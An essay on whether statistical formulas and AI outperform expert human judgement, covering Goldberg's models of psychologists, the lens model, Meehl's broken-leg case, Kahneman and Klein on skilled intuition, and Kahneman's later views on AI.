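A formula can beat an expert without containing any better idea of how the world works. Errors of judgement come in two forms. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, and noise is unwanted scatter in judgements that ought to be identical. If we measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, the two add up exactly:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

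Suppose a patient will need 10 days in hospital. A doctor reads the same file on three different days, having forgotten it each time, and predicts 11, 13 and 15 days. The errors are 1, 3 and 5, so the average squared error is (1 + 9 + 25) / 3, or about 11.7. The average prediction is 13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. The predictions differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, so the squared noise is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7. The squared bias and squared noise add up to the average squared error of 11.7.

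A formula that always returned the doctor's own average of 13 would have the same bias as the doctor, but its average squared error would be only 9 because it would have no noise. Bias and noise of the same size add equally to this average, although only bias is visible as a pattern in past results.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether this works with real experts. He used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields scores on eleven scales. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience had used the scores to rate every patient from least to most psychotic.

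Goldberg then built a model of each psychologist. He used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. The regression did not use the true diagnoses, so the model could contain only what the psychologist was already doing, minus the inconsistencies. Goldberg thought there were many of these, since clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted and do not always give the same answer to the same case.

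Twenty-five of the 29 models (86%) predicted the true diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. To check that this was not an artefact of testing the models on the ratings that had produced them, Goldberg built them from a part of the cases and tested them on the rest. With half of the cases the models still won 86% of the time, and with a tenth of them 72%. The following correlations with the true diagnosis, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, show how everyone did on the full set:

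| Predictor | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible weighted sum of the eleven scores | 0.46 |
| A simple formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

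The typical gain from replacing a psychologist with a model was only 0.03. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more, because their irregularities largely cancelled out, but it requires 29 people to read every file. Modelling that average did not improve it further, as one would expect if averaging had already removed most of the noise.

Colin Camerer counted 15 studies that repeated Goldberg's result on different tasks. However, Grove and Meehl cite a finding by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan that weights chosen at random do as well as weights taken from a judge. If so, the models succeed mostly because they are consistent, and Goldberg's result is weak evidence that the psychologists had a good strategy to copy. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) argues for formulas that give every item the same weight, and discusses using one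 to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

### The lens model

The size of a formula's advantage depends on several things at once, and an equation from the psychology of judgement separates them. Egon Brunswik pictured a person judging the world through a "lens" of cues, such as test scores or symptoms. Both the outcome and the person's judgement depend on the cues, so we can compare how each depends on them. The equation is:

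*r* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- *Re* is the predictability of the environment. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- *Rs* is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
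- *G* is the match between the judge's weights and the right ones, the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between the two leftovers, the part of the outcome that its weighted sum misses and the part of the judgement that its weighted sum misses.

The equation comes from splitting outcomes and judgements, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, into two parts. The outcome is a weighted sum of the cues, with a standard deviation of *Re*, plus a leftover with a standard deviation of √(1 − *Re*²). The judgement splits in the same way, with *Rs* in place of *Re*. Regression makes each leftover uncorrelated with the cues, so neither leftover correlates with either weighted sum. The overall correlation is therefore the covariance of the two weighted sums plus the covariance of the two leftovers.

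Suppose a psychiatrist has *G* = 0.8, *Re* = 0.5, *Rs* = 0.75 and *C* = 0. Her weights are good, but the cues only partly predict the outcome, and she applies the weights a little unevenly. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. A model of her has the same weights and applies them perfectly, so its *Rs* is 1 and its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.50, but fitting one requires records of past outcomes, which aren't needed to build a model of the psychiatrist.

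Her position improves if *C* is above zero. Her leftover then contains something true about the patients. With these numbers the two square roots are 0.866 and 0.661, and their product is 0.573, so she is more accurate than her model when

0.573 × *C* > 0.40 − 0.30

*C* must therefore exceed about 0.17. At *C* = 0.3, her accuracy would be 0.47. In general, a judge beats the model when the knowledge missing from the formula improves her accuracy more than her noise reduces it.

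In Goldberg's data *C* averaged 0.08, and by the same calculation the psychologists needed about 0.13 to match the models. But in one group of 181 patients *C* was 0.19, well above the 0.06 or so they needed, and the typical psychologist scored 0.20 against 0.13 for the typical model. The psychologists had seen only the eleven scores, so any real advantage must have come from combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot represent. A more flexible formula, such as a modern machine-learning system, could learn those combinations.

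*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects lens model results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers a slightly different set of 249 environments.) Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and models of those judges had an average accuracy of 0.64. The average *C* was only 0.05, though Karelaia and Hogarth had set it to zero in many experiments that did not report it. *C* averaged 0.03 in studies that gave the judges their cues and 0.13 in studies where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that people were using information that the researchers had left out of their models. If so, an experiment that gives everyone the same list of facts removes one of the main advantages a person might have.

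Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected the figures for measurement error and other flaws in the design of 31 studies, which increased the estimated gain from replacing judges with models. But they left out *C* because earlier work had found it to be small, so we can learn little from their result about cases where a judge knows something the model does not.

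### The broken leg

Meehl had already seen this problem in 1954 and gave an example that psychologists still use. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a probability of 0.84. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick to the equation. *C* measures this kind of knowledge, which matters a great deal but which no researcher has thought to include in the equation.

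Experts often say that their disagreements with a formula are like this. Grove and Meehl reply that any difference in accuracy has to come from the cases where the expert and the formula disagree, because when they agree they are right or wrong together. If experts were right in most of the disagreements, they would be more accurate overall. They are not more accurate overall, so their overrides must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

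However, as Grove and Meehl admit, this does not show that experts never spot a broken leg. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert disagrees with it in 20. In five of those, the expert has found something decisive and is right every time. In the other 15, the expert has weighed the usual facts inconsistently and is right in only five. The expert gains 10 cases and loses 10, so also scores 70. An expert who overrode the formula only in the five special cases would have scored 75. Grove and Meehl considered this an important research question, but in 1996 they knew of no study that addressed it. They advised setting a high threshold for overriding the formula.

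The example also suggests basing the threshold on how certain the fact and its consequences are. Anyone can see a hip cast, and nobody disputes that it keeps a man at home, but a parole board member who thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart is unsure both of the fact and of what follows from it.

Machine learning can reduce *C* when it comes from complicated patterns in recorded data, but not when it comes from unrecorded facts that perhaps only the person in the room has noticed.

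### When intuition deserves trust

The broken leg is an exception that anyone would recognise. More impressively, some experts seem to see what is wrong in case after case without being able to say how they know. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying such experts, while Kahneman had spent his studying errors of judgment. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but found that they agreed on most of the important points.

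Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that expert intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Klein's research on fire company commanders had shown how this works. He had expected them to compare two plans, but they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if that failed. Kahneman and Klein note that this takes both systems, because the plan comes to mind automatically and the imagined trial is deliberate. This is another case in which the two kinds of thinking are hard to assign to separate workers.

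Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit provide the clearest example of reliable intuition. Some could tell that a premature baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test was positive, but at first could not explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them to describe particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. The nurses had found real regularities, which others could then learn without years of experience.

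Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition can be skilled only if the situation contains valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They call an environment high-validity if identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, but a share price that is about to rise probably gives no public ones, because traders would already have acted on them. We therefore have more reason to trust a fire commander's intuition that a floor will collapse than a trader's intuition that a stock will rise.

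A highly valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, and players can learn to recognise them. People also need prolonged practice and quick, clear feedback to learn. Feedback can mislead, however. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them.

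Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that real expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify. These conditions are hard to check independently of how well the experts perform. Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible. But if we call an environment unpredictable whenever its experts fail, no evidence could disprove the theory. The lens model offers a separate check through *Re*, which measures how well the recorded cues predict the outcome, whoever is judging. Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between *Re* and people's consistency (0.08), or between *Re* and how well people's cue weights matched the right ones (−0.01). This seems to conflict with Kahneman and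 Klein's expectation of more skill where the cues are better, though many of the studies were short laboratory tasks with students, who had no time to build up the kind of experience a nurse has.

A person can also be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a review by James Shanteau that listed professions in which experts do well and those in which they do badly. The first list included livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. The second included clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors, most of whom predict what other people will do. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud.

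A therapist may be in the same position. Kahneman and Klein say that professionals such as psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and little on long-term ones. A therapist who says something clumsy can see the patient's face change. The therapist may not find out whether the patient is well three years later, because by then the patient may be seeing someone else. But the therapist's feeling of understanding the patient applies to both kinds of judgement.

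Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from long experience or from a heuristic. Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, so thin, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each man and could predict his performance. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he was just as confident in the next case. He later named this the "illusion of validity". The experts Klein studied seem less prone to it. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face the consequences of error, tend to refuse questions outside their competence.

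### When algorithms do better

Kahneman and Klein argue that studies like Grove's mostly concern environments where the cues are weak, and so do not prove experts incompetent. They know of no study in the Meehl tradition in which clinicians missed a strong, simple cue that a formula used. People find such cues quickly if they get enough practice and prompt feedback.

They think algorithms clearly outperform people in two kinds of environment. When validity is very low, people have trouble detecting weak regularities and using them consistently. Their example is consumer lending, where few borrowers default and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, which they call "an unequivocal improvement" in speed, cost and fairness. When validity is very high, people know what to do but occasionally stop paying attention. Automatic trains between airport terminals avoid these lapses.

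An algorithm does well only if someone can build it, and Kahneman and Klein list what that takes:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable outcome to predict
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

Grove and Meehl are less worried about formulas going out of date. They point out that an expert's habits also go out of date, and that a clinic can check a formula by having a clerk count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. But when a skyscraper on fire has unexpected structural damage, neither the fire commander nor a programmer trying to automate the commander's decisions has a body of similar cases to work from.

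Kahneman and Klein also agree that people must keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgement, to monitor their performance and notice relevant changes in the world. They add that this is hard because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

### Where the line falls

If the division-of-labour argument were right, the boundary between human and machine work would run between intuition and calculation. The evidence puts it somewhere else:

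| Environment | Example | A person's judgement | A formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No usable cues | the price of a single stock | no skill, though often confidence | no skill |
| Weak cues | parole, loan defaults | inconsistent | modest accuracy, usually the better choice |
| Strong cues and quick feedback | fires, sick infants | can be very good | good if someone has recorded the cues and outcomes |
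| Nearly complete regularity | airport trains | good, with lapses | better |

In these rows, whether a judgement is reliable does not depend on whether it is fast or slow. The nurse's judgement is fast and deserves trust, while the experts in Meehl's studies were often slow. Grove and Meehl describe the usual method as thinking over the evidence and often discussing it in a meeting, which is System 2 thinking by Kahneman's test of effort. So the formulas did better than deliberation as well as hunches. The experts lacked a consistent way of combining the facts.

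The first premise therefore holds for some intuitions and not for others, and it is weakest for some of the tasks that the argument would leave to people. Parole, psychiatric prognosis and hiring all seem to require a feeling for people, but the outcomes arrive late and the cues are weak. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein say that anyone can recognise when a familiar voice on the telephone sounds tired, which is also a judgement about a person. The second premise, about machines, has better support, since a formula applies its rule without tiring. But Burgess's method matched the psychiatrists by counting, without any subtle reasoning.

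Some clinicians object that a formula treats the patient as a thing and destroys the clinician's relationship with the patient. Grove and Meehl answer that making a decision and talking to the patient are separate stages. A doctor who prefers penicillin because it works better in trials can still be warm and tactful. They also argue that a practitioner who chooses a less accurate method because it feels more humane is using the patient for the practitioner's own emotional satisfaction. Their argument is strong when the patient's good depends mainly on an accurate prediction, but weaker when the conversation is part of the treatment, as in psychotherapy.

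### Kahneman's army interview

Kahneman read Meehl's 1954 book in 1955, while still in the army's psychological research unit, and had a chance to use its findings almost at once. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the army asked him to design an interview for its combat recruits. Interviewers had been talking with each recruit for fifteen or twenty minutes on a range of topics and then forming a general impression of how he would do. Follow-up studies had shown that these impressions were almost useless.

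Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each one, on such things as the recruit's past jobs, his punctuality and how often he saw his friends. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next, so that a good impression on one would not affect the scores for the others. He told them not to think about the recruit's future in the army, because a formula would combine the scores. The interviewers were furious, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a small concession, he asked them to close their eyes after finishing the six ratings, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give him an overall score from 1 to 5.

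Several months later the army collected commanding officers' evaluations of several hundred of these recruits. The sum of the six ratings predicted the evaluations much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the intuitive score the interviewers gave with their eyes closed did just as well as the sum. He concluded that intuition adds something even in a selection interview, but only after the interviewer has collected facts in a disciplined way and scored each trait separately. His final formula gave the intuitive score the same weight as the six ratings combined.

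This single case, described by its designer, cannot settle what the closing score measured. The interviewers may have noticed something that the six traits left out, which would be *C* in the lens model, or they may have summed up the six ratings well. Either way, the army could use both intuition and calculation. The interviewer asked the questions and scored the answers before forming a hunch, which went into the formula as a seventh number.

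## What did Kahneman think machines would leave to people?

Kahneman thought machines would leave very little to people, at least in the long run. In a series of talks and interviews between 2017 and 2021, he rejected the conclusion, often drawn by writers who use his vocabulary, that people should keep the intuitive and empathic work. He made his case most fully in a September 2017 talk to economists at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019). He said he saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do. He described the brain as a computer "made of meat", which is efficient and does many things in parallel but has no magic in it. He therefore found it hard to imagine that, given enough data, anything would remain that only people can do.

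This argument is about what is eventually possible, so someone could accept it and still divide the work between intuition and calculation for the next twenty years. But Kahneman also made claims about the machines of his own day and about what people are bad at now, and these bear directly on the premises of the division-of-labour argument.

### Machines with intuition

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports what Kahneman said about the win at a small gathering the following January. He called Go "a game of intuition", much less a matter of rules than chess, and said AI seemed to be imitating the intuitive skills of System 1. This impressed him because he thought the logic of System 2 was much easier to program. He also expected software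 to help executives judge proposed mergers.

If he was right about AlphaGo, the description of machines in premise 2 as a tireless System 2 is wrong. But Go is unusually well suited to acquiring intuition, because every game ends in a clear result and a program can play itself millions of times. Those are extreme versions of the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition in people. A company makes few mergers, no two are alike, and it may take years to find out whether one was a mistake. By Kahneman's own standard, AlphaGo's success is weak evidence about mergers.

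### Who has the last word

In their 2009 article, Kahneman and Klein insisted that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement. By April 2018 Kahneman's emphasis had changed. MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* reports a public conversation in New York with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which Kahneman accepted that an organisation can combine people with machines, but only if the machines "have the last word". He thought that people can supply impressions a machine can't get for itself but are bad at combining them, and that their main job should be to act as a fail-safe. For example, a bank employee who noticed that a borrower had once been arrested for fraud might stop a loan that the computer had approved. Kahneman thought such cases were rare, and that people who are allowed to override an algorithm do so too often, based on biased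 and noisy impressions.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because supervising an algorithm over time is different from overruling it in a single case. In 2018 he also described people supplying the ratings and a formula combining them, which is how he had designed his army interview in 1955. In the 2017 talk he added that where an algorithm can't replace a person, an organisation should get the person to imitate one. The interviewer's complaint about being turned into a robot was therefore a fairly accurate description of his approach.

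Kahneman did become less cautious, however. In 2009 he and Klein set demanding conditions for using an algorithm, but in 2017 he advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible", even if the algorithms do not do very well. One reason may be that he no longer had Klein as a co-author. According to their article, Kahneman usually saw the difficulties of introducing algorithms as obstacles to overcome, while Klein saw them as reasons to doubt the value of formal methods. Another reason may be the progress of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Kahneman reckoned it took off eight years before his talk, in about the year the article came out.

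The person acting as the fail-safe is also prone to automation bias, which the 2009 article warned about. Someone who steps in twice a year has little reason to stay alert for the borrower with a criminal past.

### The noise-free evaluator

Some speakers at the conference had said that people would remain unique in evaluation, which means judging how good or bad each outcome of a decision would be. Kahneman saw no reason to reserve this for people either. He proposed a program that observes one person's choices, learns what she prefers and then chooses for her. He argued that it would choose better than she does because it would be free of noise. According to the rough transcript in Equitable Growth's *Danny Kahneman on AI versus Humans*, he said this was possible "even without AI". His evidence was the success of models like Goldberg's, which beat the clinicians they imitated.

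Goldberg could check his models against patients' true diagnoses, whereas a choice has no diagnosis to check it against. This turns out to be less damaging than one might expect. Suppose three judges, faced with the same offence, give sentences of 2, 5 and 8 years. A formula that always gives their average of 5 removes the scatter:

| If the right sentence is | Average squared error of the judges | Average squared error of the formula |
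| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 6 | 0 |
| 8 years | 15 | 9 |
| 1 year | 22 | 16 |

In every row, the formula reduces the error by 6, the variance of the three sentences. Removing noise therefore helps whatever the right answer is, even if nobody knows it, which is a strong point in Kahneman's favour. But in the last row most of the error remains, and without an agreed right answer no one can tell which row applies.

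The calculation also assumes that one answer is right for every occasion being averaged. This may be true of the criminal sentence for a given offence, but it's often false of one person's choices. Suppose a woman eats at the same restaurant ten times, ordering meat seven times and fish three times. A noise-free program would order meat for her every time. That makes her better off if she ordered the fish by mistake, but if she likes a change, or wants something lighter when she is tired, the program has removed part of her preference as if it were error. Kahneman inferred noise from people responding differently to the same stimulus, but the person may have changed between responses.

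In an interview for the *Observer*, Kahneman came close to addressing the problem of decisions that have no correct answer to check against. Adams (2021), in *Clearly AI is going to win*, asked him whether an algorithm might deliver fairer justice. Kahneman replied that the judicial system is special because some "wise" person decides. He said that medicine is noisy too, but that it has "an objective criterion of truth". He did not explain how we would tell a good sentencing algorithm from one that is merely consistent.

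A recorded outcome may also be the wrong thing to predict. In MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018), Kahneman discusses a firm that treats women badly. An algorithm that accurately predicts who will succeed there will give women lower scores, because the firm does hold them back. His remedy is to change the firm and to train the algorithm as part of that change. He still thought human bias was a bigger risk than algorithmic bias, because people can trace and analyse what an algorithm does. But the algorithm in this example is accurate and free of noise, and a person still has to recognise that success at that firm is a bad target.

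### How much human error is noise?

Kahneman told the economists that most human errors are better viewed as random noise than as bias. His favourite evidence came from an insurance company, where he and his colleagues gave six realistic cases to 50 underwriters. They expected the underwriters' answers to differ by 10% to 15%, but the figure was about 56%. Much of that variation comes from differences between underwriters. A program that copied one of them perfectly would be consistent but would reproduce her peculiarities, so the firm would need to model the underwriters' average judgment or the outcomes instead.

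The talk was a response to the economist Colin Camerer's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019), which contains some figures that fit this view poorly. They come from a study by Robyn Dawes of admissions to a doctoral programme in psychology. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how well students later did. A model that applied the committee's own weights without the noise reached 0.25. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's previous university reached 0.48. Consistency therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement, and better weights accounted for the rest. The study is far from ideal, since Dawes could follow only students whom the committee had admitted, and some of the same professors probably rated them both at admission and later.

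Camerer also looked at the part of an expert's judgements that a model of the expert leaves out. If this part were all noise, it would not recur when experts judged the same cases twice. In the few studies that allow the comparison, only about 40% of it was unreliable. The experts were consistent in the rest, which may or may not have been useful. In a later study of managers forecasting product sales, the part of their judgements that a model missed was useful, and had a correlation of about 0.30 with the results.

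Camerer explains human error by comparing people to badly done machine learning. A model with too many variables fits the cases it was trained on closely, but it also fits their chance features and so does worse on new cases. Engineers call this overfitting and limit it by penalising extra variables, whereas people are reluctant to discard information. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, 32 psychologists and students read about a real man in four instalments and answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions after each one. By the end, their confidence had risen from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy had risen only from 26% to 28%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

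Overfitting could also produce noise. Camerer imagines an admissions director who believes that musicians make good students and admits a punk drummer who then drops out. Instead of trusting musicianship less, she decides that drummers are an exception, while another director might decide that punk bands are. Each thinks she has learned something, but they now agree less.

Kahneman did not fully accept the comparison. He granted that there are similarities but thought that quite different processes produce overconfidence in people and in software. He didn't elaborate, though elsewhere he traced confidence to how well the evidence fits together, which would also explain Oskamp's result. An experiment could distinguish this account from Camerer's by giving some people two facts that agree and others ten that conflict. Kahneman's account predicts more confidence from the two facts, and Camerer's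 seems to predict more from the ten. Neither account supports the division-of-labour argument, since neither includes a better way of judging that people have and machines lack.

### Company and emotional intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook, had told the conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Kahneman thought this was probably wrong. He said that it is easy to design things that move us, such as an expressive, baby-shaped face, and that robots will have such faces. He could imagine many old people preferring a friendly, always pleasant robot with a name to being looked after by their children.

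A person can be moved by a robot without preferring it, however. The therapy students in Kahneman's story would feel strong sympathy for the charming patient, but their teacher told them not to act on it. An old man might likewise warm to the robot and still decide that he would rather see his daughter. LeCun's "always" is still too strong, because a man whose children are impatient with him might think it over and choose the robot. Darden Ideas to Action's *Rise of Social Robots* quotes the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who believes AI can help with ageing but says that human flourishing is "not about brief encounters with AI". A fair test would have to follow people who live with a robot for years.

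Kahneman went further and predicted that robots would have much higher emotional intelligence than people. He said, without citing a study, that AI already read faces better than we do, and he expected that it would come to predict how emotions develop. In an interview passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman*, he added that robots would learn quickly because they pool their experience, so all of them would know what one robot learned from watching a couple at home. The World Government Summit's summary of his 2019 talk in Dubai also gives predicting facial expressions as an example of emotional intelligence.

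Reading a face is only part of what the term usually means. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened still has to decide whether to explain more, sit quietly or fetch a relative. Pooled experience could help with this too, because the patient's face soon shows whether the choice was good. It would help less in judging whether the conversation did any good a year later, since the robot may never find out. Much also depends on what the robot's makers want from it, because a confidence trickster reads people well in order to cheat them. The old man may most enjoy a robot that is always pleasant, but it could be the wrong companion on a day when he refuses his medicine.

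### A wiser robot

Kahneman ended the 2017 talk by recalling a novelist who had asked him how a robot in a love triangle would differ from the two humans. He answered that the robot would be better at statistics, more emotionally intelligent and wiser. He said wisdom is breadth, or "broad framing", which means not looking at a decision too narrowly.

A coin toss illustrates Kahneman's point. Suppose heads wins you $200 and tails loses you $100. Many people refuse the bet because the possible loss matters more to them than the possible gain. But someone who expects to be offered a hundred such bets in a lifetime should consider them together, because the expected total gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300. A machine can easily evaluate the whole series at once.

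The bets are easy to combine because they all pay in dollars. Taking a broad view of a career or a marriage means deciding what to consider and how much each consideration counts, so this kind of wisdom depends on evaluation, where Kahneman's case was less secure. A reader who commented on Digitopoly's *Kahneman on AI versus Humans* objected that a robot could have breadth and still not be humane. After the mass shooting in Las Vegas that autumn, drivers took bleeding people to hospital in taxis and the backs of trucks. The reader thought a robot would have refused because the passengers had no seat belts. But by Kahneman's definition, that robot would have framed the decision too narrowly. The objection applies to a machine that follows the seat-belt rule, and Kahneman was talking about one that had "learned enough".

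In the 2021 interview, Kahneman said he had learned never to make forecasts, but moments later he said that AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence. He expected massive disruption, and said it was frightening that an AI might one day have demonstrably better business judgement than human leaders.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg quote Kahneman's 2017 remarks and reject them for business strategy. Their quotation joins his advice to replace people to his thoughts about the future of AI, but in the talk he based that advice on noise and meant it to cover simple formulas too. Felin and Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can hold a belief that the data do not yet support and then produce the evidence for it. They call this mismatch between data and belief "data-belief asymmetry".

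Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin had no faith in flying machines either. Weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, another inventor's machine failed in public, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wrights also studied birds, but they looked at how birds position their wings in a turn. They reduced flight to problems of lift, propulsion and steering. When they found that an earlier pioneer's figures for lift were too high, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

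Felin and Holweg then imagine a large language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to that time. Almost all the text about the cosmos would put the Earth at its centre, so the model would generate text calling Galileo deluded. They think such a model can only reproduce the most common claims in its training text.

Felin and Holweg's history is a good reply to anyone who thinks that decisions require only prediction from existing records. It is weaker as a comparison between people and machines, because LeConte, Kelvin and the astronomers who rejected Galileo were human too. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. Their claim that language models cannot solve new problems now looks wrong, since AI systems have proved theorems that no one had proved before.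 Their point about wind tunnels, that new knowledge often requires intervening in the world, may still hold. But a machine that can run experiments could intervene too, and they allow in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

The two sides mostly agree on routine decisions. Felin and Holweg accept that prediction from data works well when the future resembles the past, and Kahneman told the *Observer* that in many domains "you really want diversity and creativity", but that well-defined tasks need uniformity. They disagree about rare, important choices such as mergers. Felin and Holweg add that if every firm consults the same prediction machine, all will arrive at similar strategies and none will gain an advantage.

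Even if they are right, that does not save the division-of-labour argument. They want to leave people the work of building a theory, working out causes and testing one wing shape after another, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. In Kahneman's terms, this is much of the work of System 2.

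## Do today's machines reason by rule, or do they have something like intuition?

In premise 2 of the division-of-labour argument, machines are a System 2 that follows rules, calculates probabilities and never skips a check out of laziness. That description fits Burgess's parole count and Goldberg's equations well enough, but it fits most of what people now call AI much less well, because those systems reach their answers in other ways.

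### Three ways to reach an answer

A Bayesian program comes closest to the machine in premise 2. It keeps one table of everything that could be the case, with a probability for each possibility. For Kahneman's cab problem the table has four rows:

| Cab | Witness's report | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blue | blue | 0.12 |
| blue | green | 0.03 |
| green | blue | 0.17 |
| green | green | 0.68 |

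The program answers every question by adding up rows in a table. Before the witness speaks, the probability of a blue cab is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. After a report of blue, only two rows remain, so the cab is blue with probability 0.12 / 0.29, or 41%, and green with probability 0.17 / 0.29, or 59%. These two answers add up to 100% because they come from the same rows. This method keeps the program's answers coherent however anyone words the question, but they are only as accurate as the figures someone put in the table.

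A simple formula has no noise, but two formulas can still contradict each other. Suppose a clinic fits one formula to predict whether a patient will relapse and another to predict a relapse within a year. The second formula could give some patient a higher probability than the first, and both can't be right because every relapse within a year is also a relapse.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, organised in layers. It has no table or programmer-written rule. Instead, training adjusts the weights in the chain until the outputs match a large number of examples. The input goes through the layers once and an answer comes out. A large language model (LLM) does this each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, taking in the text so far and assigning a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are about text, so a network that gives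 "yes" a probability of 0.8 as the next word has not necessarily estimated an 80% chance that "yes" is the correct answer.

A reasoning model runs the same kind of network many times. Developers train it to write intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token depends on everything written so far. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. Each token still comes from a quick pass through the network, but a result on one line becomes input to the next, much as it does for a person with a notepad. Many of these systems can also write and run a short program, which leaves the exact calculation to ordinary software.

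### How deep learning came to be called System 1

The comparison with Kahneman's systems was familiar in AI research before reasoning models existed. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture at a large machine-learning conference, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2019) showed a slide that labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". He explained in the abstract that deep learning had mostly succeeded at perception and other tasks that people do intuitively and unconsciously, and that reasoning, planning and working out causes still lay ahead.

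Bengio hoped to reach System 2 by extending deep learning itself rather than going back to hand-written rules. He suggested that an efficient System 2 needs a good System 1, since a search through many possibilities goes faster with a trained sense of where to look. The missing abilities he described included recombining familiar ideas in a situation that never came up in training, such as escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest.

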